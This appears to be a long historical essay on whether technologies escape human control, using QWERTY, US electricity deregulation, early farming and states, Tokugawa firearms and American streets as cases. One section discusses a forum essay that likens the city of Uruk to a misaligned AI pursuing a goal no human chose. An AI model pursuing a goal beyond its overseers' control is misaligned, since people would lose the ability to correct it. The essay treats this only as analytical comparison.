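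### Does lock-in preserve worse technologies?

Economists have debated this question mainly through the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its type bars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. The United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors soon offered typewriters without type bars, some with more sensible keyboards.

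In the late 1880s, people developed touch typing on Remington's layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout that offices used, which gave offices more reason to choose it. Manufacturers could switch layouts cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn theirs, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise on "the wrong system". His main evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s on a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented. The Navy reported that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

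In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. Their 1996 *Reason* article, *Typing Errors*, describes how they found a copy of a Navy report on retraining typists at Dvorak International, after many libraries had failed to locate one. In the report, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen others given further training on QWERTY improved by only 28 percent.

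But the report measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak typists it compared the first test with the last, and for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting scores had by itself cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. They also found testimony that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

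Better studies find a smaller speed advantage for Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis cited three that put it at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, and they counted this as no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that a few percent would normally be enough to win a competitive market, so something must have protected QWERTY. The layout stayed in use after jamming stopped being a problem, though Kay also finds that it was about as good a solution to jamming as anyone could have expected in 1873.

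Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product. This is evidence against the idea that lock-in to bad products is common, but it is weaker evidence about typists, who have years of habit to unlearn.

Puffert's verdict seems right. David showed that history mattered, and Liebowitz and Margolis showed that retraining everyone would probably cost more than it was worth. But whoever is right about typing speeds, QWERTY is a poor case for studying collective control, because hardly anyone has tried to get rid of it and a typist who dislikes it can choose another layout in a computer's settings.

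Britain's coal wagons are a better example of lock-in preserving a worse technology for decades. Railways went on hauling small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Collieries owned many of them, and the law obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. Puffert cites research by the historian Scott, who estimated that large modern wagons would have saved about 56 percent of railway operating costs. Scott also found that few customers benefited from the convenience for small deliveries that another historian, Van Vleck, had cited in the small wagons' defence. The railways could not get much of the saving until most of the old wagons had gone, so it paid no railway to start replacing them. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, for much broader reasons. This ended the lock-in, and modern wagons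 soon followed.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the dilemma that such cases create. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Technology in Society*, a textbook chapter, states that people become less able to control a technology's effects as they become more able to anticipate them.

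London and Chicago show the opposite risks of trying to control a technology early and trying to control it late. Parliament began regulating electricity supply in 1882, the same year that Thomas Edison opened his pioneering power station in New York. Nobody could have known how much cheaper large systems would become, and the rules that protected local government also kept electricity expensive. Americans let the large systems grow, and when they later found reasons to object, they faced an industry with eighty years of investment behind it.

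Collingridge's dilemma describes a common difficulty well, but systems do not always keep getting harder to change. When an old system starts to fail by its own standards, its supporters may begin to look for alternatives. This happened to American utilities from the 1960s onwards.

### How the utilities lost their monopoly

The trouble began in the power stations, where efficiency stopped improving. Edison's 1882 station turned 2.5 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, and the best plants of the 1960s managed about 40 percent. But those plants were unreliable, so managers stopped ordering them and chose less efficient ones that kept running. Soon afterwards, generating units stopped getting bigger too, because turbine blades became distorted and furnaces developed faults in units of more than 1,000 megawatts. The historian Richard Hirsh calls this halt technological stasis.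 Better and bigger machines no longer made up for the rising cost of labour and materials, as they had for decades.

The energy crisis of 1973 then made fuel much more expensive, and rising interest rates added to the costs of an industry that borrowed enormous sums. Utilities that had been cutting prices for generations had to ask their regulators for increases. Customers resented this and used less electricity. Consumption had grown by about 7 percent a year since 1920, fast enough to double every ten years. Between 1973 and 2003 it grew by about 2.4 percent a year, fast enough to double only every thirty years or nearly so. Building a huge power station became risky, because there might be too few buyers for its output by the time it was finished.

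Congress responded to the crisis with a package of energy laws that President Carter had proposed, including the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). One obscure part encouraged cogeneration, in which a factory makes electricity and then uses the leftover steam in its own processes. A cogeneration plant could use 50 percent or more of the energy in its fuel. Another provision encouraged power from water, wind and sunlight. Utilities had to buy electricity from qualifying small producers at a price based on what it would have cost the utilities to generate it or buy it elsewhere.

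The law therefore gave small producers a guaranteed customer, and they did better than expected. Their plants took less time to build, put less money at risk and suited an economy whose demand was growing slowly. They also undermined the argument Insull had made in 1898. If a paper mill could generate power as cheaply as a utility, generation was not a natural monopoly, and it was hard to justify protecting utilities from competition.

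Politicians and regulators drew that conclusion during the 1980s. Congress passed another law to promote competition in 1992, and by September 2001, 23 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws letting competing suppliers sell to retail customers. Hirsh and Sovacool report that companies other than utilities owned 1.5 percent of the country's generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7 percent in 2003. Some of this increase came from existing power stations, which many utilities sold to independent companies when their states restructured the industry.

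This happened partly by accident and partly by design. Nobody intended the technical stall, which came from the limits of materials and machines. The governments that cut oil supplies in 1973 were not trying to reorganise American utilities. Congress meant PURPA to save fuel and did not foresee that it would discredit the monopoly. The later steps were deliberate. Legislators who had seen independent producers succeed chose to extend competition, and environmental groups bargained for renewable energy funding in the same laws. Eighteen states also began requiring suppliers to get some of their power from renewable sources. Texas set a target of 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009, and companies had built 1,293 megawatts by the end of 2004.

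The reformers did not get everything they had planned. California was among the first states to open its market, then suffered an electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001 that bankrupted one of its utilities. The state suspended retail competition, and other states slowed their reforms. A few years later, Hirsh and Sovacool found that the old and new companies, regulators and environmental groups had still not agreed on how the industry should work.

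By the four tests, the centralised power system was not a loss of collective control. Insull and his successors intended to create it, and most customers were content while prices fell. When that changed, Americans ended the monopoly on generation in many states within about twenty-five years, with a good deal of luck. (Getting the same industry to stop burning fossil fuels is a separate and harder problem.) The system also could not have run without people. Utility managers needed lenders, equipment makers and politicians, and they lost much of their power when those allies found they could do better by working with the newcomers.

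## Farming and the first states

Farming has had some twelve thousand years to build up resistance to change, compared with about eighty for the American power industry. Very few people alive today could live without farming. Many writers believe that it trapped the people who took it up. They argue that it brought harder work and worse health than hunting and gathering, and that by the time anyone could have noticed, there were too many people to go back. If they are right, farming is the oldest and by far the largest case of a technology escaping human control.

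The claim is both that farmers could not return to foraging and that they would have wanted to. Each part needs its own evidence.

### How population growth closes the way back

Suppose a valley feeds 100 people who live by foraging. They take up farming, which lets the same land feed 1,000, and over many generations the population grows to that number. If their descendants then went back to foraging, the valley would feed only 100 of them, and the other 900 would have to leave or starve. This would be true even if nobody forbade foraging and everybody remembered how to do it.

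The change would also be very hard to notice. A population growing by 0.1 percent a year takes about 2,300 years to increase tenfold, and someone who lived to fifty would see it grow by about 5 percent. After 700 years it would have doubled, and half the people could no longer return to foraging. Tenfold growth is a cautious assumption, because Weisdorf (2008), in *Why did the First Farmers Toil?*, reports that farmers in some places lived at more than sixty times the density of foragers.

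The economist Weisdorf built a model to explain why farmers might end up working harder than foragers. If L people share the land and each works l hours, each gets B × l^α ÷ L^(1−α) units of food, where B measures how productive their method is and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, quadrupling the population halves the food each person gets for the same hours. People burn some of this food by working and use the surplus to raise children. The population is steady when the surplus lets each adult raise exactly one child who survives.

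In the model, farmers have to do a fixed amount of work, such as clearing and planting, before they get any food. Once farming is productive enough to be worth this work, people who take it up have a bigger surplus and raise more children. The population then grows until the surplus shrinks to its old size. By then everyone works longer than their foraging ancestors did and, like them, raises one child. Weisdorf compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each family does what is best for itself and the result is worse for all.

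He calls the trap irreversible, but it could be reversed if the population shrank. He also assumes that people want surviving children more than leisure. If that was true of the first farmers, they got what they wanted, and their descendants suffered for it.

### Was farming more work?

In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee found that adults among the Dobe Bushmen of southern Africa worked only 12 to 19 hours a week to feed themselves. Findings like this made the origin of farming a puzzle. Jack Harlan, a crop historian whom Weisdorf quotes, asked why anyone would "give up the 20-hour work week and the fun of hunting".

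Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, tried to measure the difference in productivity. No one can directly measure how long Stone Age farmers worked, so he used records of recent foragers and of recent farmers who worked with hand tools where land was fairly plentiful. He included the hours farmers spend husking and grinding, which can be half their work or more, and the labour that goes into seed and into grain that spoils in storage.

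Foragers got an average of 1,662 kilocalories per hour of work, and cereal farmers got 1,041, or 63 percent as much. That percentage fell to 58 or 59 when Bowles allowed for the risk of a bad harvest and the months between doing the work and eating the food.

His sample was small and the foragers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 590 kilocalories. If there were really no difference, the chance of such a large gap was below 1 in 200 by one statistical test, but only below about 1 in 13 by another. The data therefore support the claim that early farming was no more productive than foraging much better than the claim that it was 40 percent less productive. The paper's title makes only the first claim.

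Correcting for most of the known biases would widen the gap. Recent farmers have metal tools and better crops, and the grain harvested from each seed has risen at least fourfold in the last seven centuries. Recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want, whereas many early foragers had rich coasts and rivers. But early farmers probably had more land to choose from, so Bowles raised all his farming figures by 7.9 percent, using an estimate from millet growers in The Gambia in 1949.

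Bowles argues that people took up farming, even on these terms, a little at a time. A foraging family gets some of its food easily and some with great effort, so growing a patch of barley can be a better use of time than its least productive foraging, even if it is much worse than the average. But this doesn't explain why people later gave up foraging almost completely, because a family that mostly farms will forage only for the foods that are easiest to get. For that stage, Bowles points to population and war. Settled families could raise more children, and farmers had stores to defend and greater numbers to fight with, so they may have pushed their neighbours out. Farming could then have spread widely even if few foragers ever chose it.

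### What the skeletons show

Since the 1980s most studies of skeletons have found that people became shorter and had more bone disease after the change to farming, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review of how adults came to digest milk. In western Europe, some studies found a height difference of about 10 centimetres. But much of Europe's farming population descended from immigrants, who may have been shorter for genetic reasons.

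Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues dealt with this in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022) by studying bones and DNA from the same people. They estimated the height of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their bones and compared it with a genetic score for height. After adjusting for genetic score, the 46 people from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 centimetres shorter than the 23 from before it (P = 0.040, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time). When they also adjusted for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres and the P value rose to 0.12, too high to rule out chance. The scores explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height.

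A larger study has since weakened the case. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans* (2025), Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues measured the thigh bones of 659 people with known DNA. They found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and that genes accounted for at least part of the difference.

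Europe may also be the wrong place to study what happened to people who took up farming themselves. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, examined 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In the Levant, where farming began earliest, men started getting shorter about 20,000 years ago, long before farming began. Their height stayed about the same from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago. Body size was stable in China too. In South Asia, by contrast, *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports a sharp fall of 1.2 standard units between the foragers and later populations.

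So farming seems to have harmed the health of some populations and had little effect on others. Height is also an imperfect guide to what people would have preferred. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that in the central Mediterranean, bodies became smaller while women had children at shorter intervals, and suggests that energy may have gone into reproduction rather than growth. Short farmers with bad teeth but large families might still have preferred their lives to those of taller foragers.

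### Why early states grew grain

Several thousand years passed between the first farms and the first states, so farming did not lead automatically to kings and taxes. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott argued that the choice of crop made the difference, because grain suited tax collectors. It ripens above ground and all at once, so an official can arrive at harvest time, see how much there is and take a share. Scott called grain "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable, and 'rationable'", as quoted in the newsletter Adjacent Possible. Cassava is harder to tax because farmers can leave the roots in the ground until they want them, and the roots are heavy with water and rot soon after they are dug up.

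In Scott's account, people may have pooled their grain willingly at first, as insurance against hunger. They came to depend on the central store and got used to supervision, while the people in charge learned how to measure grain and organise labour. By 3000 BC there were city-states with kings, compulsory labour and punishments for people who did not pay.

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar idea on more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. Those that lived on cereals had more levels of authority, while fertile land by itself made no difference. Societies that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm. States might have made people grow grain, which would produce the same pattern, so the researchers relied on how well soil and climate suited cereals compared with roots. They found a similar result after 1492, when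 crops crossing the Atlantic changed which plants grew best in each country. They say that none of their tests is conclusive.

*State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to estimate which changes came first. Grain most likely came before states, and taxes tended to follow grain. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. Some of the samples were small, and other researchers doubt that crops mattered so much. *The Origins of States* summarises the work of David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who think states formed where the land was rich and people had few good places to move to.

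Farmers may have gained something from being taxed. In Mayshar and colleagues' model, stored grain attracts bandits as well as rulers, and farmers do better with one ruler who keeps the bandits away. The model assumes that the ruler sets a tax rate and sticks to it, which real kings often did not do.

### Slow starts and a reversal

Many societies stayed partway between foraging and farming or turned back, whereas we would expect few to have done so if farming trapped everyone who tried it. Archaeologists now commonly describe the change to farming in the Fertile Crescent as a "mosaic-like and protracted process", in the words of *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation in relation to emerging cereal cultivation*. *Macro-Process of Past Plant Subsistence from the Upper Paleolithic to Middle Neolithic in China* reports that cereals made up only 21 percent of the plant remains at 40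 sites in northern China dating from 9,000 to 6,000 years ago. People there kept eating wild plants for thousands of years after they began growing millet.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow see this kind of evidence as a sign of freedom. The blog essay *Uruk, or Was Civilization a Mistake?* (2023) counts them among the writers who think that some past peoples moved back and forth between ways of living, and that later societies should have kept that option. If they are right, people still had choices for a very long time after farming began. This is consistent with the population argument, because people lose the option of giving up farming only as their numbers grow, and in many places they grew slowly.

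Neolithic Britain went further and largely gave up growing cereals. Stevens and Fuller first reached this conclusion in 2012 from more than 700 radiocarbon dates on crops and edible wild plants, and they defend it in *Alternative strategies to agriculture* (2015). They use the number of dates from each period as a rough measure of population. Cereals arrived in about 4000 BC and the population rose quickly. After 3350 BC it fell steeply, and there is little or no trace of cereals until about 2300 BC. By then, the population of mainland Britain was about a quarter of its earlier level. People seem to have lived on herds and wild foods such as hazelnuts. Stevens and Fuller attribute the change to a colder, wetter climate that made harvests unreliable.

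Bishop, in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, objected that farming had continued in parts of Scotland. Stevens and Fuller agree about the Scottish islands, where people grew barley until about 2850 BC. For the mainland, they answer that only four of Bishop's thirteen sites clearly had more than ten grains, and that grains from later periods often move down into older soil. Of the crop remains they dated directly, 19 percent were from 500 BC or later. They accept that a few farms may have survived.

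The British case shows that people can get out of the trap, though the missing three quarters of the population may have starved. The simple version of the trap cannot explain why people relied less on cereals from about 3650 BC, some three centuries before the crash, while their numbers were still growing. Cattle probably helped feed them, which would mean that Britons never went back to foraging alone. Nothing suggests that they collectively decided to abandon their fields.

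### Uruk as a misaligned AI

*Is the founding epic of Judaism a story about people escaping enslavement*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the city of Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, to an artificial intelligence with the wrong goal. The essay counts any organisation as an AI if we can predict its behaviour only by treating it as something that makes plans. In its account, Uruk began as a temple that stored grain against famine. Hungry people supported whatever filled the granary, so the city produced more and more grain at the expense of the people who grew it.

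According to the essay, families came to depend on the granaries and on canals that only the city could maintain, so leaving meant hunger. Officials treated workers as interchangeable and paid them fixed rations. Similar cities then appeared hundreds of kilometres away, though nobody in Uruk had planned them. In the essay's account, temples, canals and rulers were all means of producing grain, a goal that no human ever chose.

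Mesopotamians complained about the labor that farming required. In their epic of Atrahasis, the lesser gods go on strike because they hate digging canals, and the other gods create humans to do it for them. Peasants also ran away to the hills and marshes, rulers cancelled debts, and Hammurabi had his laws carved in stone where anyone could inspect them. One view is that these remedies worked slowly, over thousands of years, and only because the fields failed when the peasants left. An AI that ran its own machines would not depend on human labor in this way.

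One reply to the essay is that people faced harsh natural limits long before Uruk existed. Foragers who found too little food died, and wild land limited their numbers whatever they wanted. Canal work replaced one harsh condition with another that may have been easier to understand and plan for. The city also benefited some people while harming others, and Sumerian scribes left both praise of grain and complaints.

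This reply is right that judging Uruk against free and healthy foragers makes foraging look too good. But once people depended on officials for food, they could petition, overthrow or run away from those officials, and a king, unlike a drought, could cancel debts. The essay makes Uruk more mysterious than necessary. Priests and kings who lived on grain had an obvious reason to want more of it, so much of what happened there looks like a few people controlling the many.

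### Control where nobody could have chosen

Nobody chose the change to farming, so it meets the first of the four tests. It is impossible to say whether it meets the second, because the first farmers left no writing, though each small step probably appealed to the people who took it. There is no sign that any large group tried to undo the change and failed, so there is no evidence that it meets the third. It fails the fourth, because farming would end within a season or two if people stopped sowing.

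By this standard, farming was not a loss of collective control, mainly because no collective control existed beforehand. A camp of foragers could decide whether to plant barley, but no council or treaty covered the Fertile Crescent, and a camp that refused might be outnumbered by neighbours who had accepted. The change also took two thousand years, too long for anybody to notice it. People had as little control over farming as if they had tried to stop it and failed, but this is not evidence that an institution able to act would have been powerless.

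The first states were different because they had rulers who chose to tax people and make them work. Their subjects could sometimes escape or resist. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (Sestito, 2022) describes centralised government as short-lived for much of history because people fled, rebelled or died of disease. Individual states kept collapsing, but this form of society eventually spread almost everywhere, and no peasant revolt could have prevented that.

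Rulers of these states depended heavily on their subjects to grow grain and dig canals. That gave them a reason to keep their subjects alive, but an equally good reason to stop them from leaving. Scott describes city walls as a means of confinement as well as protection. Sumerian peasants benefited most from being needed when they could escape to a nearby marsh.

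## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Unlike the first farming societies, seventeenth-century Japan had a government that could decide what to do about a new technology, the gun. Its rulers had won power in wars that musketeers helped decide, and then kept the peace for more than two centuries. Writers often cite the case as proof that a society can give up a powerful weapon.

### From two muskets to whole armies

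*Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), repeats the traditional story that a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. The island's lord bought two of their matchlocks, muskets that fire when a burning cord touches the powder, and told a sword maker to copy them. Simpler handguns had already reached Japan from China, and some historians think pirates and traders brought muskets from Southeast Asia before the Portuguese came.

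Japan was then in its Warring States period, more than a century in which regional lords called daimyo fought one another for territory. By the time Japanese armies invaded Korea in 1592, about 30 percent of their soldiers carried guns. The Date family of Sendai sent 100 gunners to that war. For the Sekigahara campaign in 1600, the family raised 1,200 gunners, who made up 45 percent of its force. Tokugawa Ieyasu won that campaign, and his family ruled the country as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868.

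Restrictions on weapons began before the Tokugawa took power. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was completing the unification of Japan, ordered villagers to hand in their swords, bows, spears and guns. In 1607 the shogunate tried to confine gunmaking to the town of Nagahama. It later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether they made guns or not, so they would have no reason to sell unauthorised ones. By 1639 it had expelled the Portuguese, and it kept a close watch on the few foreign traders who remained.

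### Perrin's story and the village guns

The best-known account of what happened next is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*, first published in 1979. Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword, leaving the country almost free of guns for more than two hundred years. Writers who relied on his book explained that guns in commoners' hands threatened the samurai, and that samurai honour was tied to the sword. Enomoto (2018) suggests in *Giving Up the Gun?* that the story appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

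Historians of Japan have rejected the claim that the Japanese gave up guns, because archival records show that guns remained common. Enomoto cites records from the Matsumoto domain, where villagers held more than 1,000 guns in 1687 and the domain's warriors held 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which thousands of villagers fought government troops, the local lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639. Gunsmiths in the town of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, sixteen years after the Japanese had supposedly lost interest in them. Officials enforcing Hideyoshi's order of 1588 mostly targeted swords, because its main purpose was to distinguish warriors from everyone else.

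Villagers wanted guns to frighten or kill the wild boar and deer that damaged their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for most of the period people thought of village guns as farm tools. In 1839 officials in a single village, Sanbagawa, counted 94 guns and then found six more. Villagers came to see their guns plainly as weapons only from the 1840s, when people grew afraid of masterless samurai and roaming gangs.

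The authorities cared more about how people used guns than about whether they had them. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that they would not shoot each other, and villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them only as signals. According to Enomoto, lords kept to this understanding largely because they would have lost their legitimacy by shooting their own people. Villages did much of the daily supervision themselves, and one refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish.

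Samurai kept their guns too and turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and manuals. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes how guns moved from the battlefield into ceremonies that showed off the shogun's power.

Gun development did stop. By 1700, Sakai's output had fallen to about 500 guns a year, or perhaps far fewer. Gunsmiths needed official approval for their sales, and old matchlocks were good enough for farmers scaring off boar. Perrin was right that Japanese military technology stood still for a very long time, but the Japanese regulated guns rather than abandoning them. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun law to the Allied occupation rather than the samurai. After 1945, the occupiers ordered the Japanese government to disarm the population.

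### Did guns create stronger governments?

Even if the Tokugawa state kept guns under control, guns might have created that state. Historians have long made a similar argument about Europe. In the version that Geoffrey Parker defends, cannon could knock down medieval castles, so engineers designed low forts that could withstand cannon fire. Capturing these forts took long sieges and large armies, and rulers had to build more efficient governments to pay for the armies. But guns and strong governments developed together in Europe over several centuries, so it is hard to tell which came first.

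Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, used Japan to separate the effects of guns from those of government, because muskets arrived there at a known date, 1543. If guns were the cause, strong governments and large infantry armies should have appeared well after that date, since few soldiers carried muskets into battle until the 1560s. If governments came first, the changes should have started earlier.

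Morillo found that after 1477 the daimyo carved out compact domains, wrote law codes, taxed their subjects more effectively and moved warriors into castle towns to keep watch on them. They also began to rely on massed foot soldiers. In about 1481, one daimyo advised his successors that a man with a sword worth 10,000 cash could not beat a hundred men with spears worth 100 cash each. Morillo explains that such armies need a strong government because foot soldiers can withstand a cavalry charge only if each man trusts his neighbours not to run. That trust usually comes from drill, which requires a government that can assemble the men and feed them while they practise. When muskets arrived, daimyo gave them to formations that already existed.

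This evidence is stronger for the changes in government than for the growth of armies. Morillo admits that hard figures are scarce for the decades just after 1477, and the domain armies of 10,000 men or more that he cites date from 1559 or later. One domain's forces grew from 7,000 in the 1560s to 36,000 in 1585, while muskets were spreading. Guns may have sped up this growth more than he allows, but they cannot have started the political changes.

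Morillo thinks competition among the daimyo drove those changes. After unification ended the competition, gunpowder technology "developed no independent momentum", even though the domains survived and kept their own warriors.

Social mobility ended as well. While the daimyo were at war, they needed villagers as soldiers, and a capable villager could rise into the samurai class. In peacetime, the Tokugawa turned the classes into legal castes. This fits the idea of implicit alignment, because villagers lost a way to advance once rulers stopped needing them to fight. Villagers kept some bargaining power because the lords still depended on their crops.

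### How rivalry can decide the outcome

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was working on AI governance at Google DeepMind in 2025, has built a general theory on this kind of competition. He calls the theory military-economic adaptationism, and Japan is his main case.

Suppose twenty kingdoms share a plain and somebody invents a terrible new weapon. One king adopts it and the other nineteen refuse. In each generation, every kingdom with the weapon either conquers a neighbour that lacks it or frightens that neighbour into adopting it. Counting conquered land as armed, the number of armed kingdoms grows from one to two, four, eight and sixteen, and reaches all twenty in the fifth generation. The nineteen kings refused freely, but their refusal only delayed the weapon's spread. Their descendants can still choose their own music, marriage customs and style of weapon, as long as the choice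 does not affect who wins.

Economic rivalry can work the same way. Any way of life needs resources to survive and spread, so it has to compete for them. Dafoe gives the example of Britain, where a national grid replaced a patchwork of local electricity suppliers when the local systems became too expensive. In his doctoral thesis, he added the environment as a constraint, because a society that beats all its rivals may still exhaust its land.

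Actual conquest can be rare, since governments imagine what a rival could do to them and adopt weapons in advance. Dafoe acknowledges that this makes the theory harder to test, because a government that arms itself out of fear looks much like one that does so out of admiration for military greatness.

Opponents of determinism used to say that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe replied in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

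### Where the theory applies

Dafoe thinks that determinists and social constructivists have mostly been studying different scales. He compares them to scientists studying the sea. Some look at the ripples and find that wind and thrown stones cause them. Another records water levels around the world and finds that they follow the Moon. Both are right. A historian who follows a few bicycle makers for twenty years sees people arguing about designs, whereas one who compares civilisations over a thousand years sees those with more effective technology replacing the others. The theory is about the second kind of pattern, so it is little help in predicting what a particular town or firm will do next year.

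It also requires rivals who can reach each other. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, noted that an island could safely lag behind for much longer than a country on the open steppe. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly in modern times and that the world shares more of a common culture than it did a century ago, both of which could loosen the constraint. He added that politicians in almost every country still respond to claims about losing ground to an adversary.

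The theory predicts that a society can neglect a powerful technology for as long as it has no rivals, but must catch up quickly or lose its independence when rivalry returns. Japan's history after 1600 fits both predictions. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, and demanded that Japan open to trade. In Dafoe's account, the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned the following year, and he said he would bring more. After fifteen years of conflict over how to respond, a new government took power in the emperor's name and set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

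Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate had paid gunsmiths not to make guns until Japan "lost the technology". This claim, which is close to Perrin's version, is wrong, but the theory does not depend on it. Japan had plenty of matchlocks in 1853, but after two centuries without a serious war it could not match a steam fleet.

The Tokugawa had already used guns to defeat their rivals at home, and they stopped improving them while the sea kept foreign armies away. They never refused a decisive weapon while a rival was threatening them with it. Japan is therefore good evidence that an arms race can stop when the rivalry behind it stops, but it does not show that one side can safely drop out while the others carry on. It is also a single case. Dafoe chose it because it illustrates his theory unusually clearly, and he says few other cases are as clear.

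### Escaped technology or failed agreement?

In the example of the twenty kingdoms, the weapon does nothing by itself. Smiths make it and soldiers carry it, and the danger would end if every king gave it up. The kings cannot do this because none of them can be sure that the others will keep their word. This is a failure of coordination between people rather than an escape of technology, because the weapon's apparent power comes from the kings' fear of one another.

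The two explanations partly overlap, however, because technology helps determine who the rivals are. Japan's isolation was safe only while foreign navies could not easily threaten its coast, and steamships changed that even though nobody in Japan had agreed to compete. The kings also cannot negotiate over which inventions win wars, since that depends partly on physics.

The cause matters a great deal to anyone looking for a remedy, though it may make little difference to the people living through it. The nineteen kings did not choose the result, did not want it and could not prevent it, so by the four tests they lost control. If technology drove itself, the only remedy would be to stop people inventing things, but if rivalry drives it, people can keep the invention and change the relations between the rivals.

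The Tokugawa shoguns controlled Japan's regional lords, the daimyo, by making them travel regularly to the capital, Edo, and keep their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. A lord who wanted to start an arms race would have had trouble hiding it and even more trouble paying for it. Commoners had no vote on these rules, so a few people were controlling the many, although commoners also got a long peace.

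The shogunate had no power beyond Japan's coast, but the events of 1853 were still under human control, because the American government had decided to open Japan and sent Perry to do it. The competition among the industrial powers that built fleets like Perry's is a better candidate for a process that nobody controlled, since no authority ruled those powers as the shogunate had ruled the daimyo.

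## Cars in American and Dutch cities

The United States and the Netherlands were both rich democracies, and in the early 1970s road crashes killed people in the two countries at about the same rate. Americans are now about three times as likely as the Dutch to die on the road, and in much of urban America it is hard to hold a job or buy food without a car. The car was much the same machine in both countries, so something other than the technology must explain the difference. Military rivalry cannot explain what happened to either country's streets, because neither risked foreign conquest by keeping cars out of its cities.

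### Who belonged in the street

In 1910 most Americans, including many motorists, would have agreed that city streets were not for fast driving. *Street Rivals* (2007), by the historian Peter Norton, describes how that view changed within twenty years. At first, city people walked, traded and played in the street, and thought it was open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Cars were worth buying because they were faster than horses and more flexible than streetcars, so by that standard anyone who used one as its maker intended was misusing the street.

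Motor vehicles probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under sixteen, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Safety parades had floats showing cars as demons, and parents dedicated monuments to dead children. Juries usually made the driver pay. States set low speed limits, often around ten miles per hour in cities, but the police could hardly enforce them.

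Many people therefore wanted a device called a governor, which would stop a car from exceeding a set speed. In a 1926 survey, two out of three police chiefs were in favour. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law that would require governors set to 25 miles per hour. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that voters rejected the law that November by 92,427 to 14,012. At least about two-thirds of the signers must have voted against it or not voted.

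The law's opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, while its supporters had $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer. Norton attributes the defeat to a massive and well-funded campaign by the local car trade, but five times as much money is a poor explanation for more than six times as many votes. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the law. Some objections were reasonable, such as that visitors would have needed governors too, and that any driver could still have coasted downhill in neutral at full speed.

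### The campaign against jaywalking

The petition frightened the car industry even though the industry won the vote. Manufacturers, dealers and motor clubs concluded that they had to change people's idea of what a street was for. Laws alone had not worked. When police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

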